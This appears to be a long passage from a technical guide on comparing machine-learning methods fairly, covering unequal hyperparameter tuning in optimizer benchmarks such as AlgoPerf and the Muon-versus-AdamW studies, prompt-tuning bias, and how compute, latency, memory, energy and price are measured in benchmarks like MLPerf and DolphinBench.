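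Giving each method the same number of trials isn't automatically fair either. In the sentiment experiment, one trial of logistic regression took under two seconds on an ordinary processor, while one trial of the neural network took 39 seconds on a GPU. The methods also had different settings to search over, and each trial is more likely to find good settings when the search range is narrow and well chosen.

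### A competition that includes tuning in the rules

Optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, are the best-studied case. The usual choice for language models is AdamW. Its most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update. Another setting, weight decay, shrinks the weights slightly each time. Researchers have proposed well over a hundred optimizers, typically in papers reporting significant benefits, but most people who train networks have never used most of them.

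Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, see a conflict of interest in tuning, because the team that invents an optimizer usually also controls the baselines. They add that no experiment can compare two optimizers in general. A name like AdamW covers a family of algorithms, one for each combination of settings, and an experiment tests only the members that its search happened to pick, so searching a different range of learning rates can change which optimizer wins.

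AlgoPerf, a competition run by the industry consortium MLCommons, requires entrants to submit their tuning procedure along with their optimizer. The organisers fix eight workloads, each with its own dataset, model, target score and time limit, and run everything on identical machines. Entrants control little beyond the update rule, the order of the training data and the batch size (how many examples the model sees per update). The winner is whoever reaches the targets fastest.

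There are two sets of tuning rules. Under "external tuning", entrants supply one range of settings for all workloads, and the organisers draw five configurations from it and count the fastest. They repeat this five times with new seeds and take the median, so that one lucky draw can't decide the result. Under "self-tuning", the entry has no settings for a user to choose, and any searching it does counts towards its runtime. It gets three times as long as an entry under external tuning.

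*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first round, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo won the external track, training about 28% faster on average than a well-tuned relative of AdamW. Shampoo is a matrix-based optimizer that works on each layer's weights as a block, whereas AdamW adjusts every weight separately. Schedule Free AdamW won the self-tuning track by about 8% and was the only entry in that track to beat the baseline. On the seven workloads that both it and the external-track baseline could handle, it was about 10% faster, even though that baseline had five machines' worth of parallel tuning.

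These gains are modest, but the evidence for them is much better than in the usual paper because the methods' inventors did not run the comparison. The averages need some care, since no entry hit every target. For the 28%, Kasimbeg and colleagues penalized misses only mildly, treating a run that missed its target as if it had finished just after the time limit. One entry came third in average speed-up despite getting valid times on only four of the eight workloads. The official score penalizes misses more heavily, which favored reliable entries, and Shampoo won on that score although it was fastest on just two workloads.

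The main objection to AlgoPerf is how much compute it needs. Scoring the round took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, or more than five years on a single machine. To reduce this, the organisers suggest cutting the five repeats to three and dropping the extra workload variants that they used to catch overfitting. The eight workloads included a translation model but no language model of the kind behind chatbots, and the organisers suggest adding one.

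### Retuning AdamW

Papers on new optimizers have claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Many of them took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW without being any better than AdamW with a tuned learning rate.

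They tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, in the same way. Starting from roughly the published settings, they varied one setting at a time (eight in total for AdamW) over a grid of values, kept a new value if it lowered the loss (the model's prediction error) by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. In one example, a longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch then cut it to 3.263. They did the full search on six combinations of model size and data, and searched only the settings that mattered on six more. For the largest model, they predicted the best values from a fitted curve. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003 over the predicted values.

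They measured speed-up in data:

speed-up = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimizer needs.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and Soap did best, with speedups of about 1.3 to 1.4 times on small models, but this fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size the advantage no longer appeared in task performance: AdamW averaged 67.2% over ten tasks and Muon 67.0%. Soap's paper had made the most accurate claim, 1.4 times, and its researchers were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately.

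Giving every optimizer the same settings would have been unfair, even though it seems like a controlled experiment. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

The study searched one setting at a time, which can miss good combinations. A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues also ranked the optimizers differently, with two refinements of AdamW ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the much smaller batches used in the other team's most thorough tuning, and partly to that team's lighter tuning of the learning rate on larger models. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the disagreement. Both teams tried to be fair, yet their choices about tuning and hardware still affected which optimizer won.

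### Which gains held up in 2026

Wen and colleagues extrapolated from the decline in Muon's advantage between small and large models that it would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Later work on bigger models suggests otherwise. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens, and both Soap and Muon consistently beat AdamW. To make the comparison fair, they scaled the optimizers' updates to a matching size so that a learning rate could carry over from one optimizer to another. This is sensible when a single run is so expensive, but it is not the same as searching separately for each optimizer's best rate.

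Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, suggest that weight decay partly caused the decline. They replaced it with Hyperball, a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball kept a speed-up of 20% to 30% over AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. They also report a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but they picked the settings for both of those runs by hand.

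This time the team was testing its own invention, so the conflict of interest that Dahl and colleagues describe applies. The public logs of a contest that fixes the model and data and counts training steps provide a useful outside check. A tuned version of ordinary Muon reached a loss of 3.2790 in 3,325 steps. Muon with Hyperball reached 3.2782 in the same number of steps, which is hardly an improvement. Hyperball helped Adam more, cutting the steps from 5,625 to 4,875, though the AdamW figure comes from a single run.

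In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) measured how much of a gain came from tuning by testing the claim that Muon works better if weight decay fades along with the learning rate during training. When both versions shared one setting, fading weight decay beat constant weight decay by 0.035 bits per byte (another measure of prediction error), equivalent to a 1.52-fold saving in compute. After Xin tuned both versions, the gap shrank to 0.0026 bits per byte, a 1.03-fold saving. More than 90% of the original gain had therefore come from a setting that happened to suit the new version better.

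The remainder was probably real, since the fading version did better with all four seeds. It also seemed to grow with model size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051 in a simpler search across three sizes. But the largest model had only 15 million active parameters, the two larger sizes had one seed each, and several of the best settings lay outside the range Xin searched.

Xin also tested the usual shortcut of tuning small models and extrapolating. Settings predicted from the two smaller sizes made results on the third worse by 0.0014 to 0.0020 bits per byte. That would hardly matter to someone training a model, but it is a large error when comparing methods that differ by only 0.005.

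How much tuning a user can afford matters for Muon too. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, gave Muon and AdamW 23 configurations each on four small language and vision workloads. With the same amount of training data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. They then asked what would happen to someone who could try only a few of the 23, chosen at random. The figures show how much worse the result would be, on average, than the same optimizer's best:

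| Configurations tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Muon loses more from a small tuning budget, but it could still perform better overall, because each column compares an optimizer only with itself. The percentages also depend on which 23 configurations went into the pool. A pool with more bad learning rates would make any optimizer look harder to tune.

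All these speed-ups are measured in data or training steps. Muon does more arithmetic per step, so some of its lead disappears when measured by training time. With equal training time, Akhtar and colleagues found AdamW ahead on language and Muon ahead on vision, using a basic implementation of Muon. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that, on models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, Muon had lower loss than AdamW at the same step for most of training, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

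The combined evidence supports an advantage in data of perhaps 10% to 30% for matrix-based optimizers at around a billion parameters. That is worth having when a training run costs millions, but it is much smaller than the twofold gains the early papers claimed.

### Extra tuning that the results table hides

Sometimes two systems have the same stated budget but very different budgets in practice. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found this problem in their own AutoML tool, Orcetra, a program that takes a table of data and searches for a good model within a time limit. They compared Orcetra with two established tools, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 513 datasets, allowing 60 seconds for each. Orcetra did best on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%. Orcetra is a fairly plain random search, and its lead was too large to be genuine.

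One fault was that Orcetra checked the clock before starting each new model but never interrupted one already running. It used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. The other fault was that Orcetra scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score, while its rivals chose a model using training data and then scored it once on the test set.

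Zhang and Zhao fixed both faults and reran the comparison on 143 of the datasets. They moved the selection to a validation set, had a separate process stop any search that ran too long, and gave each tool an equal share of the machine. Orcetra's share of wins on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining leads over the other two tools were small enough to be due to chance.

The rerun also recorded what Orcetra would have reported if it had still been choosing on the test set. On the 104 datasets that allowed a comparison, choosing on the test set raised Orcetra's share of wins from 32.7% to 37.5%, but raised its accuracy by only 0.27 points on average. Such a small gain could change the winner because the margins were also small. In the original classification results, Orcetra's median lead over its better rival was 0.10 points.

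Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the other 20 points to unequal computing time. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fit one earlier result well. In a 30-second test against FLAML alone, the median times were almost equal, and Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets. If peeking adds about five points, something else must have helped. Orcetra did far exceed the time limit on some datasets, but Zhang and Zhao reran only the 60-second comparison, so each fault's contribution is still uncertain.

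Even their easiest recommendations would have exposed the problem. A column for the time each tool actually used would have shown the overrun, and a count of the candidates it tried would have helped readers judge how much selection might have affected its result.

### Tuned prompts

With language models, developers often tune the prompt. A program writes many versions of the instructions, tries them on sample questions and keeps the one that scores best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that researchers should evaluate the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying. For a given tuning budget, this means estimating the average score on fresh questions of whatever prompt the tuner returns. That score is usually lower than the one the prompt got on the questions used to pick it.

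SIREN starts after the tuner has finished and left a shortlist of prompts. It randomly splits a separate pool of questions in half. It uses scores on one half to set each prompt's weight, then applies those weights to scores on the other half to get the estimate. SIREN repeats this over ten splits, averages the results and computes error bars that account for the selection.

They tried it on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with eleven open models, two tuners and four budgets. The winner's own score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuner. Reporting that score could also reverse the decision about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

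Those figures probably overstate the problem, because SIREN weights prompts almost equally. A prompt that gets 30% of the questions right receives only about 11% more weight than one that gets 20%. The chosen prompt is therefore compared with something close to the average prompt on the shortlist, whereas a developer would normally deploy the best one. Some of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is the real benefit of choosing a better prompt, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes the two effects.

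Another method in the same experiments isolates the bias better. It also splits the questions repeatedly, but it picks the single best prompt on one half and scores that prompt on the other. Its estimates averaged 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's own score in all four combinations of subject and tuner. That gap still matters when the gain from tuning is a point or two.

On the maths questions, GLM-4 scored 25.5% with its default prompt and 25.7% with the winning one, but prompts picked on one half of the questions averaged 24.8% on the other half, so the apparent gain was not real. Yi-1.5 went from 19.6% to 21.4%, and the split-half check gave 21.1%, so tuning does seem to have helped. SIREN's estimate for Yi-1.5 was 19.3%, which would wrongly discourage a developer who planned to use only the best prompt.

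### Tuning that nobody recorded

A tuning budget includes only the search that developers counted and leaves out what people learned beforehand. Dodge and colleagues point out that there is often no way to measure how much past experience has narrowed the ranges worth searching for a popular method. AdamW's customary settings come from years of other people's training runs, so a researcher who starts from them benefits from tuning that the budget doesn't count. Giving AdamW and a month-old optimizer twenty trials each therefore favours AdamW.

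The bias can also favor the new method. Its inventors spend months working on it before the official experiments begin, dropping versions that fail and learning which settings most affect the results. Few of them log this work, and they seldom spend as long on the baseline.

Even AlgoPerf couldn't remove the effect of past tuning. Only one external-track entry reliably reached the target for ResNet-50, an image classifier that researchers have been tuning since 2015. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that, because the model is so well studied, the organisers may have chosen an unusually good range of settings when they set the target.

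For these reasons, Dodge and colleagues ask for better reporting instead of trying to define a fair budget. Researchers can state the ranges they searched, the number of trials for each method and how they chose the winning configuration. They can also report, for example, that they first spent three months tuning their own method by hand, even if they can't measure how much that helped.

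## Measuring compute, runtime, memory, energy and price

One tuning trial can take far longer than another, so comparing tuning effort requires a measure of resource use, as does any claim about efficiency. The usual measures are arithmetic operations, time, memory, tokens, energy and money. Which of two methods is more efficient often depends on the measure chosen.

### Arithmetic operations

A neural network spends most of its effort multiplying numbers by its parameters (the weights it learned in training) and adding up the products. Researchers count these steps as floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most of these models, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. With N parameters, running the model therefore takes

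operations per token ≈ 2 × N.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. It takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because the program computes one set of gradients for the weights and another for the signals between layers. That makes 6 × N operations per token, and for D training tokens

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations. Once trained, the model uses about 14 billion operations for each token it reads or writes. Both estimates leave out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the text, so the estimates are too low for long documents.

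The attraction of this count is that anyone can work it out from a description of the model, and it comes out the same on every machine. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, recommended it for those reasons. They were protesting against a field that bought better scores with more computing. In their sample of 60 conference papers, between 75% and 90% of those at each of three conferences mainly aimed at accuracy. They summed up the cost of a result R as

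Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H,

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training set and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. H is the part that papers usually leave out. If the developers of the 7-billion-parameter model did 20 full-size training runs before they were satisfied, the result took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, not 4.2 × 10²². The equation is a simplification, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged. It ignores repeated passes through the data, for example, and assumes that every experiment costs the same.

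The definition of an operation varies. Multiplying two lists of n numbers item by item and summing the products takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. According to *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021), this can count as 2n − 1 operations under one definition or n under another. Two papers can therefore report operation counts that differ by nearly a factor of two for the same model.

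A low count also doesn't guarantee a fast program. Chips spend time fetching numbers from memory and exchanging them with other chips, and *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out that operation counts capture neither. Some operations can run side by side while others have to wait for an earlier result. *The Framework Tax* (2023) describes the usual way to express the shortfall, which is utilization: the operations per second that a program achieves, divided by the chip's theoretical peak. With that number,

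training time = operations / (chips × peak speed × utilization).

On 256 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the same 4.2 × 10²² operations take 4.7 days at 40% utilization and 9.5 days at 20%.

### Time, latency and throughput

Wall-clock time is the time a program takes from start to finish. It is useful because it includes everything that slows the program down, but it depends on the chip, the software and whatever else the machine is doing. Even machines of the same model give different timings, as a later section explains. A training time is almost meaningless without the type and number of chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours gives GPU-hours, which at least prevents a developer from looking more efficient just by using more hardware.

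The speed of a trained model has two common measures. Latency is the time one request takes, and throughput is the number of requests or tokens the system handles per second. If a system processes a batch of 100 images in one second, its throughput is 100 images per second, but its latency is one second. Larger batches usually increase both throughput and latency.

*Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (Li, 2026) tested a model with 72 billion parameters. Each request had about 500 input tokens and got a 256-token reply.

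| Requests at once | Output tokens per second, all requests | Time within which 95% of requests finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 15.9 seconds |
| 8 | 93.4 | 22.2 seconds |
| 16 | 127.7 | 36.3 seconds |
| 24 | 120.5 | 64.1 seconds |

Raising the number of simultaneous requests from one to 16 multiplied throughput by almost eight, but the slower requests took more than twice as long. At 24, throughput fell and the slower requests took even longer. A vendor could truthfully advertise either "128 tokens per second" or "16 seconds per reply", but no user would get both at once. For chat, the wait before the first token also matters, and at 24 simultaneous requests it reached 37 seconds for the slower ones.

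### Memory

Peak memory is the most memory a program uses at any moment. If it exceeds what the machine has, the program crashes or becomes very slow, so peak memory can matter more than speed to someone with one small GPU.

Training takes far more memory than running the finished model. With the Adam optimizer and the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each of two running averages. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, not counting activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. When running the model, the weights take 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 GB.

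A running language model also needs memory for the conversation so far. For each token, every layer stores a key, which later tokens use to judge whether the earlier one is relevant, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. The layer does this separately in several parallel parts called heads. The size of this store, the KV cache, is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number,

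where the 2 covers the key and the value. With 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A conversation of 32,768 tokens then takes exactly 4 GiB. All users share one copy of the weights, but every conversation needs its own cache, so 16 such conversations take 64 GiB. A memory figure for one short prompt is therefore a poor guide to what a busy server needs.

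The way people measure peak memory can also mislead. *MemVanta* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2026) compares its program for running language models on ordinary processors with little memory against llama.cpp, a popular program for the same job. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, MemVanta reduced peak memory by 47.5%, from llama.cpp's 7.24 GiB to 3.80 GiB. The paper also reports that MemVanta was 14.5 times slower at reading the prompt and 5.1 times slower at writing.

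In a shorter task with a hard memory limit of 3,584 MiB, MemVanta finished and llama.cpp crashed. But llama.cpp finished when the limit was 3,840 MiB, about half its peak in the other test. This is probably because an operating system keeps parts of the model file in memory while there is room and drops them when there isn't. The 47.5% figure therefore describes the memory the two programs occupied when plenty was available, and the saving in the memory they need may be much smaller.

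### When the metrics disagree

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, collected cases in which the choice of metric changed the conclusion. Their simplest example uses only the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. Smaller patches give the model more tokens to process but barely change its number of weights.

| Patch width in pixels | Parameters | Operations per image | Time per image |
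|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.5 million | 78.54 billion | 7.17 ms |
| 16 | 86.6 million | 17.63 billion | 1.30 ms |
| 32 | 88.2 million | 4.42 billion | 0.39 ms |
| 64 | 95.3 million | 0.93 billion | 0.11 ms |

The version with the most parameters is the fastest by a factor of 65, so using parameter count to estimate runtime would rank the four versions in reverse order.

Operation counts also depend on what is defined as one operation. With 16-pixel patches the model processes 197 tokens, and multiplying that by its 86.6 million parameters gives 17.1 billion, close to the 17.63 billion in the table. Each multiplication and its addition must therefore count as one operation in the table. The 2 × N rule counts them separately and would give about 34 billion.

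Operation counts and running times agree fairly well in this table, as they often do for variants of one design, but they can disagree across different designs. EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers, were among the most accurate for a given number of parameters or operations, but another family, Swin Transformers, was the most accurate at a given speed. This isn't surprising, because EfficientNets came from a search for designs with few operations. Some tricks that cut operations by 75% even make a program slower on GPUs, which handle one large multiplication better than several small ones.

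A model can be efficient in compute but not in memory, and mixture-of-experts models are the most important example today. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so by the 2 × N rule it needs 74 billion operations per token. That is about half the 140 billion needed by an ordinary "dense" model with 70 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, however, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 1,342 GB, almost ten times the dense model's 140 GB.

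Measured energy depends on both the total and the active number of parameters. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu et al., 2026) compared Qwen 3 models on Nvidia B200 GPUs. A dense model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. A model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, does less arithmetic per token than the dense model but used more energy because it had to be spread over more GPUs.

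Researchers often try to make a comparison fair by matching one metric, and this can create a new unfairness. Matching parameters puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, since they trade memory for arithmetic on purpose. Matching operations can cripple the baseline instead. Dehghani and colleagues cite a comparison in which the new model had 425 million parameters, while its baseline, cut down to match its operations, had just 20 million. They recommend showing every available metric, plotted as curves, and more than one kind of matching where no single kind is fair. (The next section deals with such accuracy-cost curves.)

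### Tokens and energy

Token counts are a popular measure of how much work a model does when tested because they are easy to collect. But different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token takes more work in a large model than in a small one. Energy per token also depends on whether input tokens are counted. In a 24-hour run, Li's system used 3.03 joules per output token, or 0.99 joules per token with input tokens included.

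To measure a GPU's energy use, a program reads its power draw at short intervals and adds up power × time for each interval. Many papers instead multiply the running time by the chip's rated maximum power. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured 40 models and found that this method nearly always overestimated energy use, by a factor of 4.1 in the worst case, because chips rarely draw their maximum power all the time.

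Servers work on many requests at once, so nobody can read off the energy of one request directly. The benchmark first fills the server and then measures only the steady state, while the batch is as large as the server's settings allow. For language models it calculates

energy per request = (steady-state energy / tokens generated in that time) × average tokens per reply.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* uses the same method. For Qwen 3 32B on one B200, a chat reply took 0.151 joules per token × 627 tokens, or about 95 joules. With the model's reasoning switched on for hard problems, a reply took 0.312 × 7,035, or about 2,200 joules. The reasoning reply used 23 times as much energy, but only about twice as much per token, so reporting only joules per token would have hidden most of the difference. Energy per token rose because the longer replies filled the KV cache and left room for fewer requests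 at a time.

The cache can make a smaller model use more energy than a larger one. Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion parameters and Phi-3 Small has 7 billion, but Mini's cache takes three times as much memory. In the 2025 benchmark, Small used less energy per request than Mini once the batches were large enough.

Settings affect energy use about as much as the model does. *Where Do the Joules Go?* found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. It also found that, in batches of 8 to 16 requests, models using 8-bit numbers consumed more energy than their usual 16-bit versions in all seven comparisons, typically 30% more. In batches of 65 to 256, the 8-bit versions used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons. Whether an 8-bit version of a model saves energy can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *The Joule Point* (2026) reports that capping the power of large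 GPUs cut energy per request by 29% to 31% for a small loss of speed, so an energy figure should include the power setting too.

Most of these studies measure only the GPUs. Li notes that this leaves out the processor, ordinary memory, fans, power supply losses and cooling. According to the ML.ENERGY team, GPUs account for 50% to 70% of the power provisioned in a data centre. If that share held for Li's run, which used 7.92 kWh at the GPU, the total would be roughly 11 to 16 kWh. The omission hardly matters when comparing two models on one machine, but it matters a lot for claims about environmental impact.

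*TokenJoule* (2026) predicts energy from published figures for a chip's components. Its average error against measurement ranged from 3.0% to 6.8% across four sets of runs. The team validated it only on Nvidia A100 GPUs, so its accuracy on newer chips is less certain. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter warned in March 2026 that short workloads and back-to-back trials can cause problems for direct measurement.

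### MLPerf: fix the quality, then measure the speed

A system can gain speed by giving worse answers. MLPerf, a family of speed tests from MLCommons (the consortium behind AlgoPerf), therefore sets a quality target. In MLPerf Training, the score is the time a system takes to train a given model on given data to that target. For years, one of the tests was to train an image classifier to 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Entrants in the Closed division must use the given model but can choose their hardware and software. The Open division allows other models.

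Training times vary from run to run, so entrants repeat each test a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* warns that results can still vary by roughly ±2.5% for image tests and ±5% for others. If a run reaches the target in unusually few passes through the data, the organisers adjust its time upwards to avoid crediting the chip for luck.

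The latest round, Training v6.1, came out on 16 November 2026. In it, as Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports for the company, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips ran the DeepSeek-V3 test in 16 minutes with 256 GPUs and in about four with 1,024. Nvidia had already got the time down to 2.02 minutes in June's round, with 8,192 of its older GB300 chips. Multiplying chips by time gives a different order:

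| System | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 256 Vera Rubin | 16 minutes | 68 |
| 1,024 Vera Rubin | About 4 minutes | About 70 |
| 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 minutes | 276 |

The fastest system used four times as many GPU-hours as the slowest. Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast per GPU as GB300, which could account for about half of that. The rest is probably the loss from splitting one job among thousands of chips.

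Nobody can train a model like DeepSeek-V3 from scratch in two minutes, so these times can cover only a short stretch of training. MLCommons (2026) calls GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller test it introduced at the same time, "a representative sliver of end-to-end training". Dehghani and colleagues also point out that even if method A reaches a fixed target twice as fast as method B, B might still reach a slightly higher target first, and A might never reach it. They show training runs in which the settings that learned fastest at the start produced the worse model.

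MLPerf Inference measures the throughput of trained models, both "offline", where only the total matters, and in a "server" scenario with limits on latency. In April 2026, Nvidia reported 2.49 million tokens per second offline for the DeepSeek-R1 model on 288 GPUs and 1.56 million in the server scenario. The latency limit reduced throughput by 38%. Nvidia also compared two rounds six months apart, in which better software alone made GB300 chips 2.77 times as fast per GPU on the server test. A comparison of two chips therefore partly reflects how long engineers have worked on the software for each, a problem similar to the unequal tuning described in the previous section.

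Totals also depend on how much hardware a company uses. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that AMD led on DeepSeek-R1 in September's round with a cluster of 512 GPUs, while Nvidia used 288. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* called the April results only partly comparable because the chipmakers chose different configurations, models and scenarios.

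A newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, publishes throughput, latency and power together, so readers can compare systems' energy efficiency at the same response speed. Koparkar reports that, at equal response speed on the Kimi K3 model, Vera Rubin delivered "more than 10x the throughput per watt" of GB300. MLCommons had not yet verified the result.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
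| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, all requests | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Wait for first token, slowest 10% | At least 4.7 seconds | At least 2.3 seconds |

Dividing throughput by power gives 410 tokens per second per kilowatt for Vera Rubin and 37 for GB300, a ratio of 11. The throughput ratio per GPU is 28. Both ratios are correct, but "the same response speed" refers to a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user, and the wait for the first token was twice as long on Vera Rubin. To meet that minimum, GB300 handled only one request per GPU, so it gained little from batching. With a lower minimum, the ratio could be quite different.

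### Price, and why latency belongs beside it

Price is the only measure that covers chips, memory, electricity and software together, and it is the one most buyers care about. For rented hardware, the price is the hourly rate per chip × hours × number of chips. For a model behind an API, it is the number of tokens × the price per token, calculated separately for input and output. Prices change and include the seller's profit or loss, so a reported price needs a date and can't replace a measurement of compute.

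Price also cannot stand in for energy. Suppose electricity costs $0.15 per kWh and a GPU like Li's rents for $1 an hour. The 24-hour run would then use $1.19 of electricity and cost $24 in rent. *The Joule Point* adds that with rented GPUs, whoever benefits from running at full power does not pay the electricity bill.

*DolphinBench*, from September 2026, makes both price and latency compulsory. It tests memory systems, which let an AI agent find facts from months or years of earlier conversations. The agent first processes some 500,000 tokens of messages from each of three invented office workers, then gets 600 tasks that depend on them, such as ordering coffee from the café that one of them prefers. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *DolphinBench*, argue that accuracy alone rewards waste, because a system could reread the entire history for every task. Price alone isn't enough either, since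 a provider can use larger batches or other hardware to trade money against time. (ARC Prize also publishes prices beside its ARC-AGI scores.)

Here are the five memory systems they ran with the same scaffold, Hermes, and the same language model, GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Memory system | Tasks completed | Total price | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes's own | 65.67% | $61.48 | 44.35 seconds |
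| Mem0 | 70.67% | $96.21 | 37.69 seconds |
| Honcho | 68.50% | $142.85 | 44.66 seconds |
| Hindsight | 69.50% | $84.65 | 55.31 seconds |
| Supermemory | 59.17% | $345.64 | 52.68 seconds |

If the table left out its last column, Hindsight would look better than Honcho on every measure, even though it took 11 seconds longer per task. If the table left out price, Mem0 would look better than the scaffold's own memory on every measure, even though it cost 56% more. Buyers can decide whether 30 more completed tasks are worth $35.

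All three researchers work at Mem0, which came first with this model and with one of the other two they tried. Its lead over Hindsight was seven tasks out of 600, which could easily be luck. The comparison between language models is even less reliable, because the team kept only tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could complete when given the relevant messages, and this selection accounts for part of that model's lead. The price includes processing the history but the time per task doesn't, so a memory system that does its work in advance looks fast. These problems don't weaken the case for the extra columns, and readers can check the results because the team released the cost calculations and a full record of every run.

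### Matching the metric to the claim

The right metric depends on what the claim is about.

| Claim | What to measure | What to hold fixed or state |
|---|---|---|
| A better algorithm | Operations or training tokens needed to reach a given score, and wall-clock time | Same data, hardware and tuning effort; how operations are counted |
| Faster hardware | Time to a quality target, or throughput within a latency limit | Same model; number of chips, power and software version |
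| A better system to deploy | Price and latency per task, and peak memory | Same tasks; load on the server and date of the prices |
| Less harm to the environment | Measured energy per task, multiplied by the carbon emitted per kWh | Which equipment the measurement covers, and where and when it ran |

A claim about an algorithm's efficiency needs both operation counts and timings, because an algorithm with fewer operations may not run faster on any real chip, and a shorter runtime may come from better programming rather than a better algorithm. A claim about environmental impact has to state where the computation ran, because the same run emits far more carbon on a coal-heavy grid than on a hydroelectric one. For that reason, Schwartz and colleagues considered carbon a poor way to compare algorithms.

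AI companies often object that their compute figures are trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, because a rival who roughly knows the number of training operations and the model's size can use the 6 × N × D formula to estimate how much data the model was trained on. But deployment claims can be reported without revealing secrets. Rathi and colleagues priced and timed agents built on closed models without knowing how many parameters the models had or how many chips they ran on. The objection doesn't apply to hardware claims either, since chipmakers compete to publish these numbers in MLPerf.

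If a company says its new training method is twice as efficient as the old one but withholds the compute figures for both, readers can't check the claim. The company could publish the ratio from a smaller pair of matched runs, give an upper limit on the compute used, or let an outside auditor check the figures in confidence. If it won't do any of these, it can still say that its model scores higher, but it shouldn't make claims about the algorithm.

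## Comparing methods at equal cost

Reporting cost beside a score lets readers consider whether the top-scoring method did better because of its design or because more money was spent running it. Extra spending can make a large difference with language models, because a developer can often raise the score just by running the same model several times on each task.

### How extra attempts raise a score

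Suppose a model solves a task with probability 0.6 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the system has a checker that recognises success, such as a set of tests for a program, it can keep trying until an attempt passes. With three attempts allowed, it fails only if all three fail, so it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.6)³ = 1 − 0.064 = 93.6%.

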